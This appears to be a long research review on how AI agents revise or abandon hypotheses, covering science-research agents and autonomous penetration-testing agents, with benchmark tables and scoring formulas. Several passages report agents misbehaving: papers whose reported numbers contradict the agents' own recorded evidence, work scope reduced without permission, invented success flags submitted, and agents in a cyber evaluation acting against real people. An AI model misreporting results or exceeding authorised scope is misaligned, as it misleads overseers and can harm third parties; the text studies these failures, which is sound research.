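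Human experts agreed with 95.7% of the model's annotations in a sample of 25 trajectories. But they were reviewing labels and links that the model had already produced, so the check provides little information about links the model missed.

### Two hypotheses that outlived their evidence

Ríos-García and colleagues describe a trajectory in which GPT-4o was simulating silicon. The agent needed a file that specifies the forces between atoms, mistook a directory called `SW` for that file, and wrote the directory's path into its script. It kept rewriting the script through three errors. When the simulation then lost all eight atoms, the agent suggested that it had heated them too quickly. The trajectory contains six hypotheses, and the annotation shows no revision of any of them.

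However, by the time the atoms disappeared, the script pointed to a file inside the `SW` directory. The agent had evidently corrected the path without writing that its earlier belief was wrong. The graphs capture revisions that an agent states, so they can miss those that appear only in its actions.

The failure is clearer in a second trajectory, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was identifying a molecule and proposed an isopropyl ester. It simulated the compound's spectrum and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from only three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer because simulations can contain errors. This was a poor reason, since a simulation can misplace a signal slightly, but the number of hydrogens behind the signal follows from the proposed structure. The agent acted against its own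 conclusion, as agents did in the search experiment when they judged a tool useless and kept using it.

### Continuing from somebody else's reasoning

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether better reasoning early in a run would improve the rest of the run. They replayed part of an earlier run, either its first one or two steps or all but its last one or two, and let the agent continue from there. They used both successful and failed runs, with 15 trials per condition.

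Agents rarely recovered from a nearly complete failed run on the molecule and ion tasks. They succeeded at most 12% of the time, compared with at least 40% on a task that involved training a machine learning model. The researchers conclude that the agent stays anchored to its earlier faulty reasoning, and a later section examines how text already in the prompt can have this effect. On the ion task, the agent may also have had too little sample left to start again, because the replay repeated the earlier chemical tests and used up some of the limited supply.

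One or two good steps from a successful run were enough to improve results on the machine learning task. On the molecule and ion tasks, agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution, which left them little to do except give the answer.

The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate what determines success. Differences in the language models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, and the choice of harness for 1.5%. They conclude that better harnesses alone cannot repair the way agents reason. But they compared only two simple harnesses, which differed mainly in how the agent writes its tool calls. Neither tracked hypotheses or checked them against the evidence, so the comparison cannot show whether a harness that does so would help.

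### Rejecting a hypothesis after a weak test

In longer projects, agents have also dropped hypotheses too easily. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two machine learning papers that were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to graphics processors. At least one of the original paper's authors graded the agent's paper as a conference submission. The agent's two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

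One project was to build a detector that warns when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model have changed in character. The agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original study, called it a "huge leap" to go from a few unsuccessful signals to the conclusion that none would work.

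The other project was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but settled on one after five hours. It also gave up its most ambitious claim when an early test found no effect.

The agents' experiments were weak, which was a bigger problem than their trust in negative results. The experiments used small datasets that the agents had picked by hand or generated artificially. Suppose a hypothesis has an even chance of being true, and a small experiment would detect a real effect 30% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time. If the experiment finds nothing, the probability that the hypothesis is true falls only from 0.50 to 0.42. If the experiment could detect a real effect 90% of the time, the probability would fall to about 0.10. An agent that treats both results as refutations will drop many true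 hypotheses.

Nobody has retested the rejected hypotheses with stronger experiments, so some of the rejections may have been correct. But the original researchers said the agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the researchers' own early approaches.

Once the two agents had settled on a direction, they kept to it. An automated reviewer rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again from a new idea, though both had more than half of their model budget left at the end and could have given the question to a subagent with no information about the earlier attempts. The task may have encouraged this persistence, because it required a paper and gave no option to report that the project had failed.

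On a smaller scale, the agents did drop claims that the evidence contradicted. In the persona project, the agent tested a rival method with the same training budget, and the result refuted the agent's main claim. In the detector project, repeating the experiments on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to misrepresent results and noted that the agents readily replaced attractive claims with negative ones.

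GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the detector project in OpenAI's Codex harness and also ran experiments that were too small, but it divided its effort differently. It spent most of its money trying out hypotheses, started scaling up a promising one late, and ran out of money in just over two days.

These are only two projects, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The researchers disagree about whether the cause is a lack of creativity, a failure of reasoning, or the agent's fixation on its first view.

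### Accepting a shortfall and writing it up

Newer models have attempted a wider range of open problems. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and set the conditions for success. Nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, attempted each problem. The agents had no time limit, and the harness could relaunch an agent up to five times if the agent judged its own work incomplete.

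None of the 135 papers met every condition. The standard is strict, since a paper fails if it misses a single item, and GPT-6 Astra passed 84% of the items about the research itself. But in 85 of the papers, the reported numbers contradicted the agents' own recorded evidence.

This fault was much rarer in some of the newer models. It appeared in 14 of 15 papers by Claude Opus 5, 5 of 15 by Claude Opus 5.5 and none by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and may have under-reported the fault in its own papers, but that would not explain the improvement between the two Claude models.

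Lee and colleagues read 64 trajectories to find out what had gone wrong. In 58, the agent accepted inadequate checks of its own work or called results satisfactory despite contrary evidence. In 34, it recognised that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution. In 21, it reduced the scope of the work without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison. Lee and colleagues describe the sample as covering all nine agents, but also as drawn from 105 submissions, the output of only seven, so it may not represent the newest models well.

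Claude Fable 5 made the first kind of error. It planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the program that launched its experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program to check that everything had run, using the launcher's list of experiments. This program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent never noticed that four planned experiments were missing. Later reviews relied on the same check, so they could not reveal the gap.

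GPT-5.6 Sol developed a new method that beat the existing one when the agent held back a fifth of the data for testing, but lost when the agent fitted it to the full dataset. After many attempts to improve it, the agent acknowledged that the method had missed its target for data efficiency and did worse on all three materials used to test whether it transferred. The agent then wrote the paper around these results.

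This agent accepted the evidence against its method but stopped looking for a better one, much as agents on long engineering tasks stop while they could still improve their score. It is impossible to say whether it stopped too early, since the problem is open and a better method may not exist. Working longer might not have helped. For a given agent, the papers that took more hours did not pass a larger share of the conditions, though this could be because harder problems take more time.

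### Tying each change of belief to a result

One proposed remedy is to make agents write down what they believe and why. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a harness used in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026), does this by keeping a permanent register of hypotheses.

To add a hypothesis, the agent states a claim, an observation the claim predicts and the probability that the claim is true. After a test, the agent attaches the result to the hypothesis as supporting, refuting or inconclusive evidence, and gives a new probability with a reason. For computed results, the agent must also certify that the set-up and output were sound. If it doesn't, the harness records the result but leaves the probability unchanged.

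The agent can declare a hypothesis supported only if its probability is at least 0.8, and refuted only if it is 0.2 or lower. It shelves any hypothesis it can't test further and gives a reason. It can refine a hypothesis or merge it with others only after evidence or a verdict is on record, so it can't derive a series of new hypotheses from an untested guess.

A GPT-5.5 agent investigated which crystal structures a fixed computer model of atomic forces favors, and why. In one run, it gave a textbook explanation based on the metal atoms' electrons a probability of 0.50. After tests lowered the probability to 0.14, the agent declared the explanation refuted. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58, and rejected that too when the probability fell to 0.18.

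The agent chooses each new probability and certifies its own evidence, so the protocol does not force it to be fair. Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 was eventually supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the high starting values may have been justified, or that the agent may not have tested these hypotheses severely enough.

They compared an agent that had the register with one that made and revised plans but had no register, running each three times on the same research goal. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating a stated belief. The design nearly guarantees this result, since only the other agent had a tool for recording beliefs. The protocol clearly produced better records, but there is no evidence yet that it improved the science, because the researchers did not compare the accuracy of the answers.

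Whether an agent resolves its hypotheses also depends on the model. On one of the questions, GPT-5.5 resolved every hypothesis, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses open on average. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses, ran calculations, and never attached a result to any of them.

### Finding out why an experiment failed

A disappointing experiment does not always count against the hypothesis, since the design may be poor or the code may not work. Many research agents respond to a failure by writing a single reflection on it, which can fix on the wrong cause. Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *One Reflection Is Not Enough*, built a system called SAGE that considers several causes before it acts:

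1. If the run produced no usable measurement, SAGE goes straight to repairing the code.
2. Otherwise, a model proposes three to five explanations. Each must cite evidence from the run and blame either the method or the design of the experiment.
3. A separate critic, which a prompt instructs to be sceptical, checks the explanations and scores how serious each problem is.
4. A fixed rule turns the most serious explanation into an action. Small problems lead to small adjustments, larger ones to a new method or experimental design, and only a fatal flaw to a new hypothesis.
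5. Before SAGE discards a hypothesis, another model judges whether the measurements were valid. If it is confident that they were, SAGE refines the experiment instead.

The last step prevents a hypothesis from being rejected because of a small or negative effect, and lets the agent report such an effect honestly. It could also lead the agent to keep a bad hypothesis, because valid measurements of such effects are what a researcher needs to refute one.

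Ma and colleagues compared SAGE with a simpler version of the same system that used ordinary reflection, on 12 topics from machine learning to particle physics. SAGE obtained relevant measurements on 11 topics and the simpler system on 5. Two of the simpler system's failures had unrelated technical causes. Excluding those two topics, SAGE succeeded on 9 of 10 and the simpler system on 5 of 10.

These gains came mostly from repairing experiments. SAGE replaced a hypothesis on only two topics, both times after what the researchers call a phantom run. In at least one case there were no usable data. The evidence had probably not refuted either hypothesis, so the study provides little evidence on whether SAGE helps agents recognise a refutation.

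SAGE's papers were better than the simpler system's, though still poor. Three human reviewers scored the papers on machine learning topics without knowing which system had written each one, and gave SAGE an average of 5.67 out of 10 and the simpler system 3.00. An automated reviewer applying the standard of a major conference gave the papers from both systems 2 or 3 out of 10.

### Rechecking every hypothesis against every result

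The best evidence that a harness can improve the answers themselves comes from *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tests a system called EpiCompass on problems with a hidden law. In NewtonBench, for example, gravity may follow an altered formula, which the agent has to recover by choosing masses and distances and observing the resulting force.

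After each experiment, EpiCompass checks every hypothesis so far against all the data and labels each result as supporting the hypothesis, conflicting with it or neutral. The model then divides its belief among the hypotheses and receives a summary of the remaining conflicts. It generates four candidates for the next hypothesis and picks one based on how well it fits the evidence and whether it opens a new direction. When the agent first submits an answer, the harness shows it the full record and lets it reconsider once.

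The table compares EpiCompass with a simple loop of reasoning and action, under the same limits on experiments. It shows the percentage of laws each got right on NewtonBench and on a chemistry benchmark about enzyme reaction speeds.

| Model | Physics, simple loop | Physics, EpiCompass | Chemistry, simple loop | Chemistry, EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6 | 60.9 | 64.2 | 79.0 |
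| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7 | 53.0 | 87.7 | 90.1 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5 | 72.1 | 69.1 | 85.2 |

Yu and colleagues also counted how often an agent recognised conflicting evidence but didn't revise its hypothesis. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on NewtonBench, this happened in 15.7% of 243 runs with the simple loop and 9.5% with EpiCompass. The rate of claims that the agent's own data did not support also fell, from 25.1% to 19.8%.

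Better revision explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers removed the components one after another, removing belief updates lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points in physics and 11.1 in chemistry. Removing the component that generates several candidates and chooses among them lowered physics accuracy by more, 6.8 points, though these figures depend on the order of removal.

The results contradict the idea that a harness has little effect on how agents handle evidence, at least for these models and tasks. But these tasks make checking unusually easy, because each hypothesis is a formula that a computer can quickly test against all past data. The agents in the persona and detector projects would have needed new datasets and hours of computing to test their rejected ideas fairly.

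## How do security agents decide when to leave an attack path?

An agent that looks for security holes rarely gets the quick, clear feedback that comes from checking a formula against past data. In a penetration test, testers attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. They map the system, look for a way in, and often must combine several weaknesses to reach their goal. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a search that starts broad and then follows promising paths in depth.

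Most attack paths give little feedback. Testers without inside knowledge see only how the system responds from outside. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) call this feedback "extremely limited" in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*. The agent gets no message when a path is closed. A failed attempt may mean that the path is wrong, but the agent may also have misused a tool or need to find a password first.

Poor feedback is a reason for patience. In the earlier example of a bug in one of two modules, an agent whose probe worked only 30% of the time was right to stay with the likelier module through four failures. That agent knew both places where the bug could be, but a security agent has to discover its alternatives and may miss the best one. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a test of frontier systems on simulated networks, found that they overlook hidden attack surfaces, the less obvious places where an attacker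 could get into a system. Practice targets also make persistence look better than it is, because their designers make sure that a solution exists, while a real system may have none.

### A habit of going deep

PentestGPT, a 2024 system that organises a penetration test as a written tree of tasks, tended to follow its first ideas for a long time. Deng and colleagues compared it with PentestGPT v2, the successor they built, on 13 deliberately vulnerable practice machines from Hack The Box and VulnHub.

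| Average per machine | PentestGPT | PentestGPT v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Branches explored | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| Steps on a branch before pivoting | 12.4 | 5.1 |
| Backtracking rate | 8% | 34% |
| Successful pivots | 0.4 | 2.6 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives about 40 steps for each system, so Version 2 seems to have spread a similar amount of work over more than twice as many paths.

On a machine called Falafel, PentestGPT obtained the scrambled form of some passwords and tried 47 times to guess the originals, without success. The scrambled text had an unusual format that pointed to a different way in, but the agent never went back to that clue. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the growing record of failures, which filled so much of the model's context that the earlier clue had little influence. Version 2 also began by guessing passwords on the same machine, but repeated failures led it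 to look for alternatives, and it found an explanation of the format in its reference library.

The researchers did not rerun the failed attempt with the clue restored, so they can't say how much of the failure came from crowding. They tested crowding separately, on 50 short security tasks with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Accuracy stayed above 90% until the context window was 40% full, then fell to 78% at 60% full and 61% at 80% full. Newer models may cope better.

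Deng and colleagues classified 200 failed runs by five earlier systems and attributed 16% of the failures to agents that committed to an attack path too early. In another 12%, the agent kept gathering information and never acted on it.

### Scoring a path by its difficulty

Version 2 keeps its tree of possible attacks outside the model's context and gives each branch a difficulty score:

$$D = 0.3H + 0.3(1-E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1-S)$$

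Here $H$ is the model's estimate of how many steps remain, scaled so that the shortest active branch gets 0 and the longest gets 1. In a pilot study, these estimates were off by about four steps on average but ranked branches fairly well. $E$ is the average strength of the evidence along the branch, from 0.3 for a guess to 1 for something confirmed, such as a working login. $C$ is the share of the context window in use, and $S$ is the success rate on the branch so far.

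If $D$ is above 0.6, the agent gathers more information before it attacks. If $D$ is below 0.3, it attacks. For values in between, the model decides which of the two to do.

To choose a branch, the program also tracks its promise $p$, an estimate of how likely the branch is to succeed. After each action the program replaces $p$ with $0.7p + 0.3r$, where $r$ is 1 for a success, 0.5 for a partial success and 0.1 for a failure. It then picks the branch with the highest value of

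$$p + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}} - 0.5D$$

where $N$ is the number of actions so far and $n$ is the number spent on that branch. The middle term is a bonus for neglected branches, which grows while the agent works elsewhere.

Suppose two branches have each had four actions. Branch A has a promise of 0.8 and a difficulty of 0.4, and branch B has 0.5 for both. A scores 1.62 and B scores 1.27, so the agent tries another action on A. If it fails, A falls to 1.33 and B rises to 1.30, so the agent tries A again. After a second failure, A scores 1.12 and B scores 1.32, so the agent moves to B. These scores assume that difficulty stays fixed, but in practice A's difficulty would rise a little with each failure, and the agent would switch slightly sooner.

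The program cuts a branch if its difficulty stays above 0.8 after three attempts, though it can reopen the branch if the agent later finds a password that might help. Failure alone can't trigger a cut. Because $E$ is never below 0.3, even the longest branch with no successes reaches a difficulty of only 0.71 before the program adds the term for context. The context window must be more than 45% full before the program can cut anything. The program may therefore keep a weak branch early in a run and cut it later, partly because work on other branches has filled more of the context window.

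### What the difficulty score adds

Deng and colleagues measured how much each component contributed by adding them one at a time to a basic agent running GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. The three benchmarks were 104 web security challenges, the 13 practice machines, and a simulated company network with five computers.

| Agent | Web challenges solved | Machines fully compromised | Network computers compromised |
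|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 54% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| With better tools | 68% | 9 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| With difficulty score and tree search | 77% | 11 of 13 | 3 of 5 |
| With external memory | 85% | 12 of 13 | 4 of 5 |

The difficulty score and tree search together added 9 percentage points, two machines and one network computer. The gains on machines and network computers are modest, since results on the 13 machines varied by about one machine between trials. The researchers added the score and the tree at the same time, so we can't tell from the table whether estimating difficulty helps more than keeping a list of alternatives.

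In tuning experiments on 30 runs with GPT-4o, the researchers varied the weight of the difficulty penalty, which is 0.5 in the formula above. With no penalty, the agent backtracked 12% of the time and completed 68.4% of subtasks. At 0.5 it backtracked 34% of the time and completed 73.8%. At 1.0 it backtracked 51% of the time, but completion fell to 69.8%. More backtracking helped up to a point and then did harm, but the differences are only a few points, and the researchers picked the best setting on these same runs, so some of the gain may be luck.

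Pruning involves a similar trade-off. When the program could cut a branch after two attempts and at a lower difficulty, it wrongly cut 8.4% of branches. The final settings reduced this to 2.8%, but the agent wasted about twice as many attempts on hopeless branches.

Version 2 may have given up too early on PlayerTwo, the one practice machine it never compromised. The way in was a custom communication protocol with no public documentation. The agent identified the right service, but the program cut the branch after three failed attempts, and nobody knows whether more would have worked. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't distinguish a hopeless path from one that needs a new idea, because both produce failures and long estimates.

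### A second opinion on a stuck branch

An agent that has just failed at something 20 times may be a poor judge of whether to continue, since its context is full of those attempts. *MazeRunner* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the work among three agents. A Strategist plans the test as a graph of tasks, an Executor carries out one task at a time, and a Reviewer examines any task that fails. A shared database stores the tasks and every clue found so far.

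The Reviewer decides whether the path was wrong, the Executor made a mistake, or something was missing, such as a password. It also checks the failed output for new clues. The Strategist then repairs the task, adds the missing step or moves to another branch. If the Strategist gives up on a task, the program blocks everything that depended on it but keeps the earlier results so other branches can still use them.

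Li and colleagues tested the system on ten Hack The Box machines released between February and April 2026, with a limit of 20 million tokens per run. They compared it with PentestGPT v2 and with Claude Code, a general coding agent, running all three systems on the same two models. The table shows the share of subtasks completed and the number of machines on which the agent gained at least ordinary user access.

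| System | Subtasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Access, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Subtasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Access, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MazeRunner | 47.7% | 6 | 39.6% | 4 |
| PentestGPT v2 | 36.2% | 2 | 36.9% | 3 |
| Claude Code | 34.2% | 2 | 32.9% | 2 |

MazeRunner's lead is clear with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but small with DeepSeek, where it completed four more of the 149 subtasks than PentestGPT v2. Each combination had one run per machine, so chance could explain a gap that small.

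The Reviewer seems to matter most. On five machines with GPT-5.2, removing it lowered completion from 73.5% to 51.5% and raised token use by more than 80%, as the Executor kept working on dead ends. Removing the shared database lowered completion to 58.8%. But Li and colleagues chose machines on which the full system had already gained access, which may exaggerate how much both parts help.

The three systems also failed in different ways. PentestGPT v2 often repeated itself in runs that did not gain full control of the machine. On one machine, 281 of its 390 commands with Claude Sonnet 4.5 were repeats, errors or otherwise unproductive. Claude Code tended to stop early. Li and colleagues found that it had dropped a workable path in 6 of its 20 unsuccessful runs, compared with 4 of 17 for MazeRunner and 2 of 19 for PentestGPT v2. These counts are small, but they suggest that a system built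 to leave bad paths can also drop workable ones.

Switching also helps little if the agent only considers familiar options. On a machine called Garfield, MazeRunner went through one common type of attack after another and never tried the unusual one that the machine required.

### Two accounts of the same system

Deng and colleagues portray PentestGPT v2 as an agent that changes course readily, while Li and colleagues found it stuck in loops. Part of this difference comes from the tests, since Li and colleagues used newer machines and told agents not to consult published solutions. Li and colleagues argue that the original results were inflated because the agent could search the internet for walkthroughs. That objection is harder to make against Deng and colleagues' result from a live competition in 2025, where version 2 compromised 10 of 13 new machines before official solutions were available.

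The two papers may also have tested different programs. Deng and colleagues describe a single agent guided by a tree search, while Li and colleagues describe a derivative of Claude Code that creates helper agents as it runs. If the version that looped did not use the difficulty score as published, its loops are not evidence against the score.

Agents may not need elaborate search systems. Peng and colleagues tested 13 open-source penetration testing systems and two coding agents on the same set of web challenges. The coding agents had only general tools and a short prompt, but they scored 72 and 69, better than most of the specialised systems. Reference libraries like the one that helped on Falafel often hurt performance. Three of the six systems that had one improved significantly without it, because mismatched entries had led the agents to pursue the wrong weakness.

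Peng and colleagues also found that submitting a wrong "flag", the secret string that proves success in these challenges, can end a run while the real path is still open. Eight of the 13 systems submitted an invented or mistaken flag at least once. Running them with Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did not eliminate the problem.

### Do newer models still go too deep?

Counting how often an agent changes commands can hide its persistence with a failed assumption. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as real adaptation only if the agent revises its assumption, gathers evidence that could distinguish between the possibilities, resolves a missing requirement or adopts a substantially different strategy. Trying another tool while keeping the same failed assumption is repetition.

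In one study, five language models judged the best recorded runs of several agents in two attack scenarios on the same simulated company network. Four of the five judges named failure to revise as the main problem in a run by Claude Opus 4.5 and in another by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Overall, the judges blamed poor planning more often. No human checked the verdicts, and the judges saw only the best runs, so the study can't show how common failure to revise is. It does suggest that strong models of late 2025 still sometimes failed to revise.

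The evidence on later models is mostly indirect. Li and colleagues say that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from 2026, sometimes found working attack paths outside the standard solutions by reading feedback and revising its actions, without an elaborate planning system. They give no figures, and they say these successes often took large and unpredictable amounts of computation.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in March 2026, reports how success changed with the token budget. AISI ran the tests with Irregular, a company that evaluates AI systems for security risks. Older models had usually stopped improving early, partly because they recovered poorly from failures. Models from November 2025 onwards made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10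 to 50 million tokens.

Larger budgets matter even more on long attacks. "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

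An agent that never left its first path would improve like this only if that path happened to be right. So the newest models tested switch paths, make slow progress along good ones, or both.

### Why a rising curve says little about timing

Suppose a system has 20 equally likely attack paths, one of which works, and checking a path properly takes 1 million tokens. An agent that leaves each failed path after 1 million tokens has a 50% chance of success with 10 million tokens and always succeeds with 20 million. An agent that spends 5 million tokens on each path has a 10% chance with 10 million tokens, 50% with 50 million and 100% with 100 million. This slower agent wastes four-fifths of its tokens on paths it has already checked properly, yet its success rate keeps rising throughout the range of token budgets that AISI tests. An agent that never leaves its first path has a 5% chance of success,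 however many more tokens it gets.

A rising curve therefore rules out complete fixation, but agents may still leave paths far too late. The curve could also rise because a long attack takes many steps. To tell these possibilities apart, evaluators would have to record how many paths an agent opened, how much it spent on each one after its last useful finding there, and whether it returned to any. None of the three AISI posts reports this. They do suggest that some effort is wasted, because the average amount spent per success falls at first as the budget grows, then rises again. AISI attributes the rise to runs that have already gone wrong or face a problem the model can't solve, but it did not measure how often each happens.

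More effort helps less in some defensive work than in attacks. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared attack challenges with investigations, in which an agent searches security logs to reconstruct a past attack. On the attack challenges, raising the spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt lifted DeepSeek v4 Flash's score from 76% to 86%. On investigations, doubling the limit to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, though it made about 500 more tool calls. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% with roughly an eighth as many calls. Some models could answer many of the investigation questions from memory, so this comparison partly reflects what they already knew.

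These tests also leave out a major downside of staying too long. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so an agent loses only tokens when an attempt fails. On a defended network, repeated failures could reveal the attack. Changing course can also be harmful if nobody authorised the new path. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had acted against real people and organisations, which a later section covers.

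## Why do agents persist with failing lines?

PentestGPT's 47 failed attempts to guess passwords on one practice machine could have several causes. The agent may have kept going because it had already put so much work into guessing, because its earlier commands gave it a pattern to continue, or because another guess always looked easier than starting on something new. It may have concluded that guessing was hopeless and guessed anyway. Or its training or instructions may have led it to keep trying. More than one of these can be true, but for each cause, a different change would make an agent leave a failing line sooner.

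| Explanation | What should make the agent leave sooner |
|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Learning that someone else did the earlier work |
| Context | Removing the failed steps from the prompt, whoever did the work |
| Short-sighted choice | Comparing whole plans instead of single steps |
| Weak link from belief to action | Tying actions to the agent's judgements |
| Training | Rewarding the agent for stopping when a task is impossible |
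| Instructions | Changing what the prompt says about finishing and giving up |

### Effort already spent

People often continue a failing project because of what they have already put into it. Economists call this the sunk cost fallacy, and organisational psychologists call it escalation of commitment. If agents share the bias, an agent that made the investment should persist longer than one that inherited it, even if their prospects are the same.

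Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini a business exercise that psychologists first used on people in the 1970s. The model put $10 million into one of two company divisions, learned how that division had done over five years, and then split another $20 million between the two. In a second version, a predecessor had made the first investment. When the original division had done poorly, the model gave it an average of $4.65 million if the model had made the first investment and $5.18 million if the predecessor had. People do the opposite, investing most in a failing division when they chose it themselves.

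Two other set-ups produced much more persistence. In one, two copies of the model discussed the decision over three rounds. When they decided as equals, they escalated their commitment to the failing division in 249 of 251 trials. When one copy decided and the other only advised, they escalated in 115 of 249. In the other, the model played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it, was going through a divorce, and had a child's college tuition to pay. On average, it gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget.

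Neither result isolates the effect of sunk cost. The paired trials had no version in which someone else had made the first investment, so the two copies may just have talked each other into concentrating the money. The published figures for these trials are also inconsistent. One division's average share is given as 46% in one group, 99% in the other and 49% overall, which is impossible for two groups of almost equal size. The executive's stock options were a selfish reason to favour the failing division, and no comparison group played the role without them.

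*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found no sunk cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model read short descriptions of projects with poor prospects and chose whether to continue. Adding a sentence about past investment changed how often it continued by at most 1.9 percentage points in any of twelve versions of the test. In people, the effect is about 35 points.

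These two studies conflict less than they seem to, because o4-mini also didn't show the bias when it decided alone. Differences in the task could explain the remaining gap. Bose's descriptions stated that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which left the model little to misjudge. In the executive role, o4-mini had personal reasons to continue and wasn't told that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. The models may also differ, since each study tested only one for this bias.

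A third experiment, reported in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), did find strong persistence. It used a game designed to study sunk cost, in which players fill a net with one kind of sea animal and can abandon that goal for another kind. GPT-5 was more reluctant than people to abandon its goal and filled fewer nets as a result. Qwen3-32B was about as reluctant as people. Each model played only 40 times, and its training data may have included the published human results. The game also doesn't show that past effort was the reason GPT-5 persisted too long, since a general reluctance to switch would look the same.

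In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested whether sunk cost makes agents persist. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a summary of unproductive searches and asked them to continue. The summary described the searches as the agent's own work in half the trials and as a previous assistant's in the rest. None of the models switched strategy detectably less often when the work was described as its own. The largest difference was in Qwen3-Next, whose switching rate was 8 points higher in that condition. The agents had not done the work in either version, but a model usually has access to its earlier steps only through the prompt, so this seems a fair test. Sunk cost is probably not the main reason that agents persist in searches like these.

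### Text already in the prompt

A language model produces its next step by continuing the text in its context. After ten searches along one path, an eleventh may be the most natural continuation, even if the model didn't run the first ten itself.

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in-context locking for agents that fix on initial patterns, assumptions or habits and stop adjusting. It tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5, on puzzles with hidden rules. In one puzzle, the agent moves around a grid of letters and must work out how each letter affects its score. One letter adds two points if the number of steps so far is divisible by three and otherwise subtracts one. An agent that assumes every letter has a constant effect will never find this rule, however often it lands on the letter.

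The researchers identified locking mainly by reading trajectories. They also measured the entropy of GLM-4.5's predictions, which is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to each possible next token. Entropy is 1 bit when the model is evenly split between two tokens and about 0.08 bits when it gives one of them 99%. The median fell over the course of a run and rose slightly at the end, when the agent wrote its answer. Luo and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign of locking.

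The fall in entropy is weak evidence, because it would also occur in an agent that was successfully learning the rules or had settled into a routine format for its tool calls. Showing that earlier steps cause later ones requires changing the earlier steps while keeping everything else the same.

In their main experiment, Xiao and Yu inserted ten fabricated search steps before the agent started. In one task, the agent had to find which organisation the curator of a fictional event had founded, and the inserted steps followed the event's organising committee to an unrelated company. A control version had ten equally long steps through irrelevant documents. The agent then had 12 tool calls of its own, and the researchers checked whether any of its searches returned mostly documents from the productive path.

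The dead-end history reduced switching in eight of nine models and had no effect on the ninth, MiniMax M2.5. In seven of the eight, the drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points. Qwen3-Next had a much larger drop, from switching in 87% of runs after the neutral history to 23.5% after the dead-end history. Both histories were equally long, so length can't explain these differences.

For most models, though, the effect was modest. All except Qwen3-Next always switched after the neutral history, and still switched more than 80% of the time after ten steps in a dead end. The prompt also told agents to continue "from where you left off", which a model could reasonably take as a request to stay on the same path. In a smaller experiment, the researchers rigged the early search results so that agents reached the dead end themselves. Many answered before reaching an ordinary search, but those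 that reached one generally switched.

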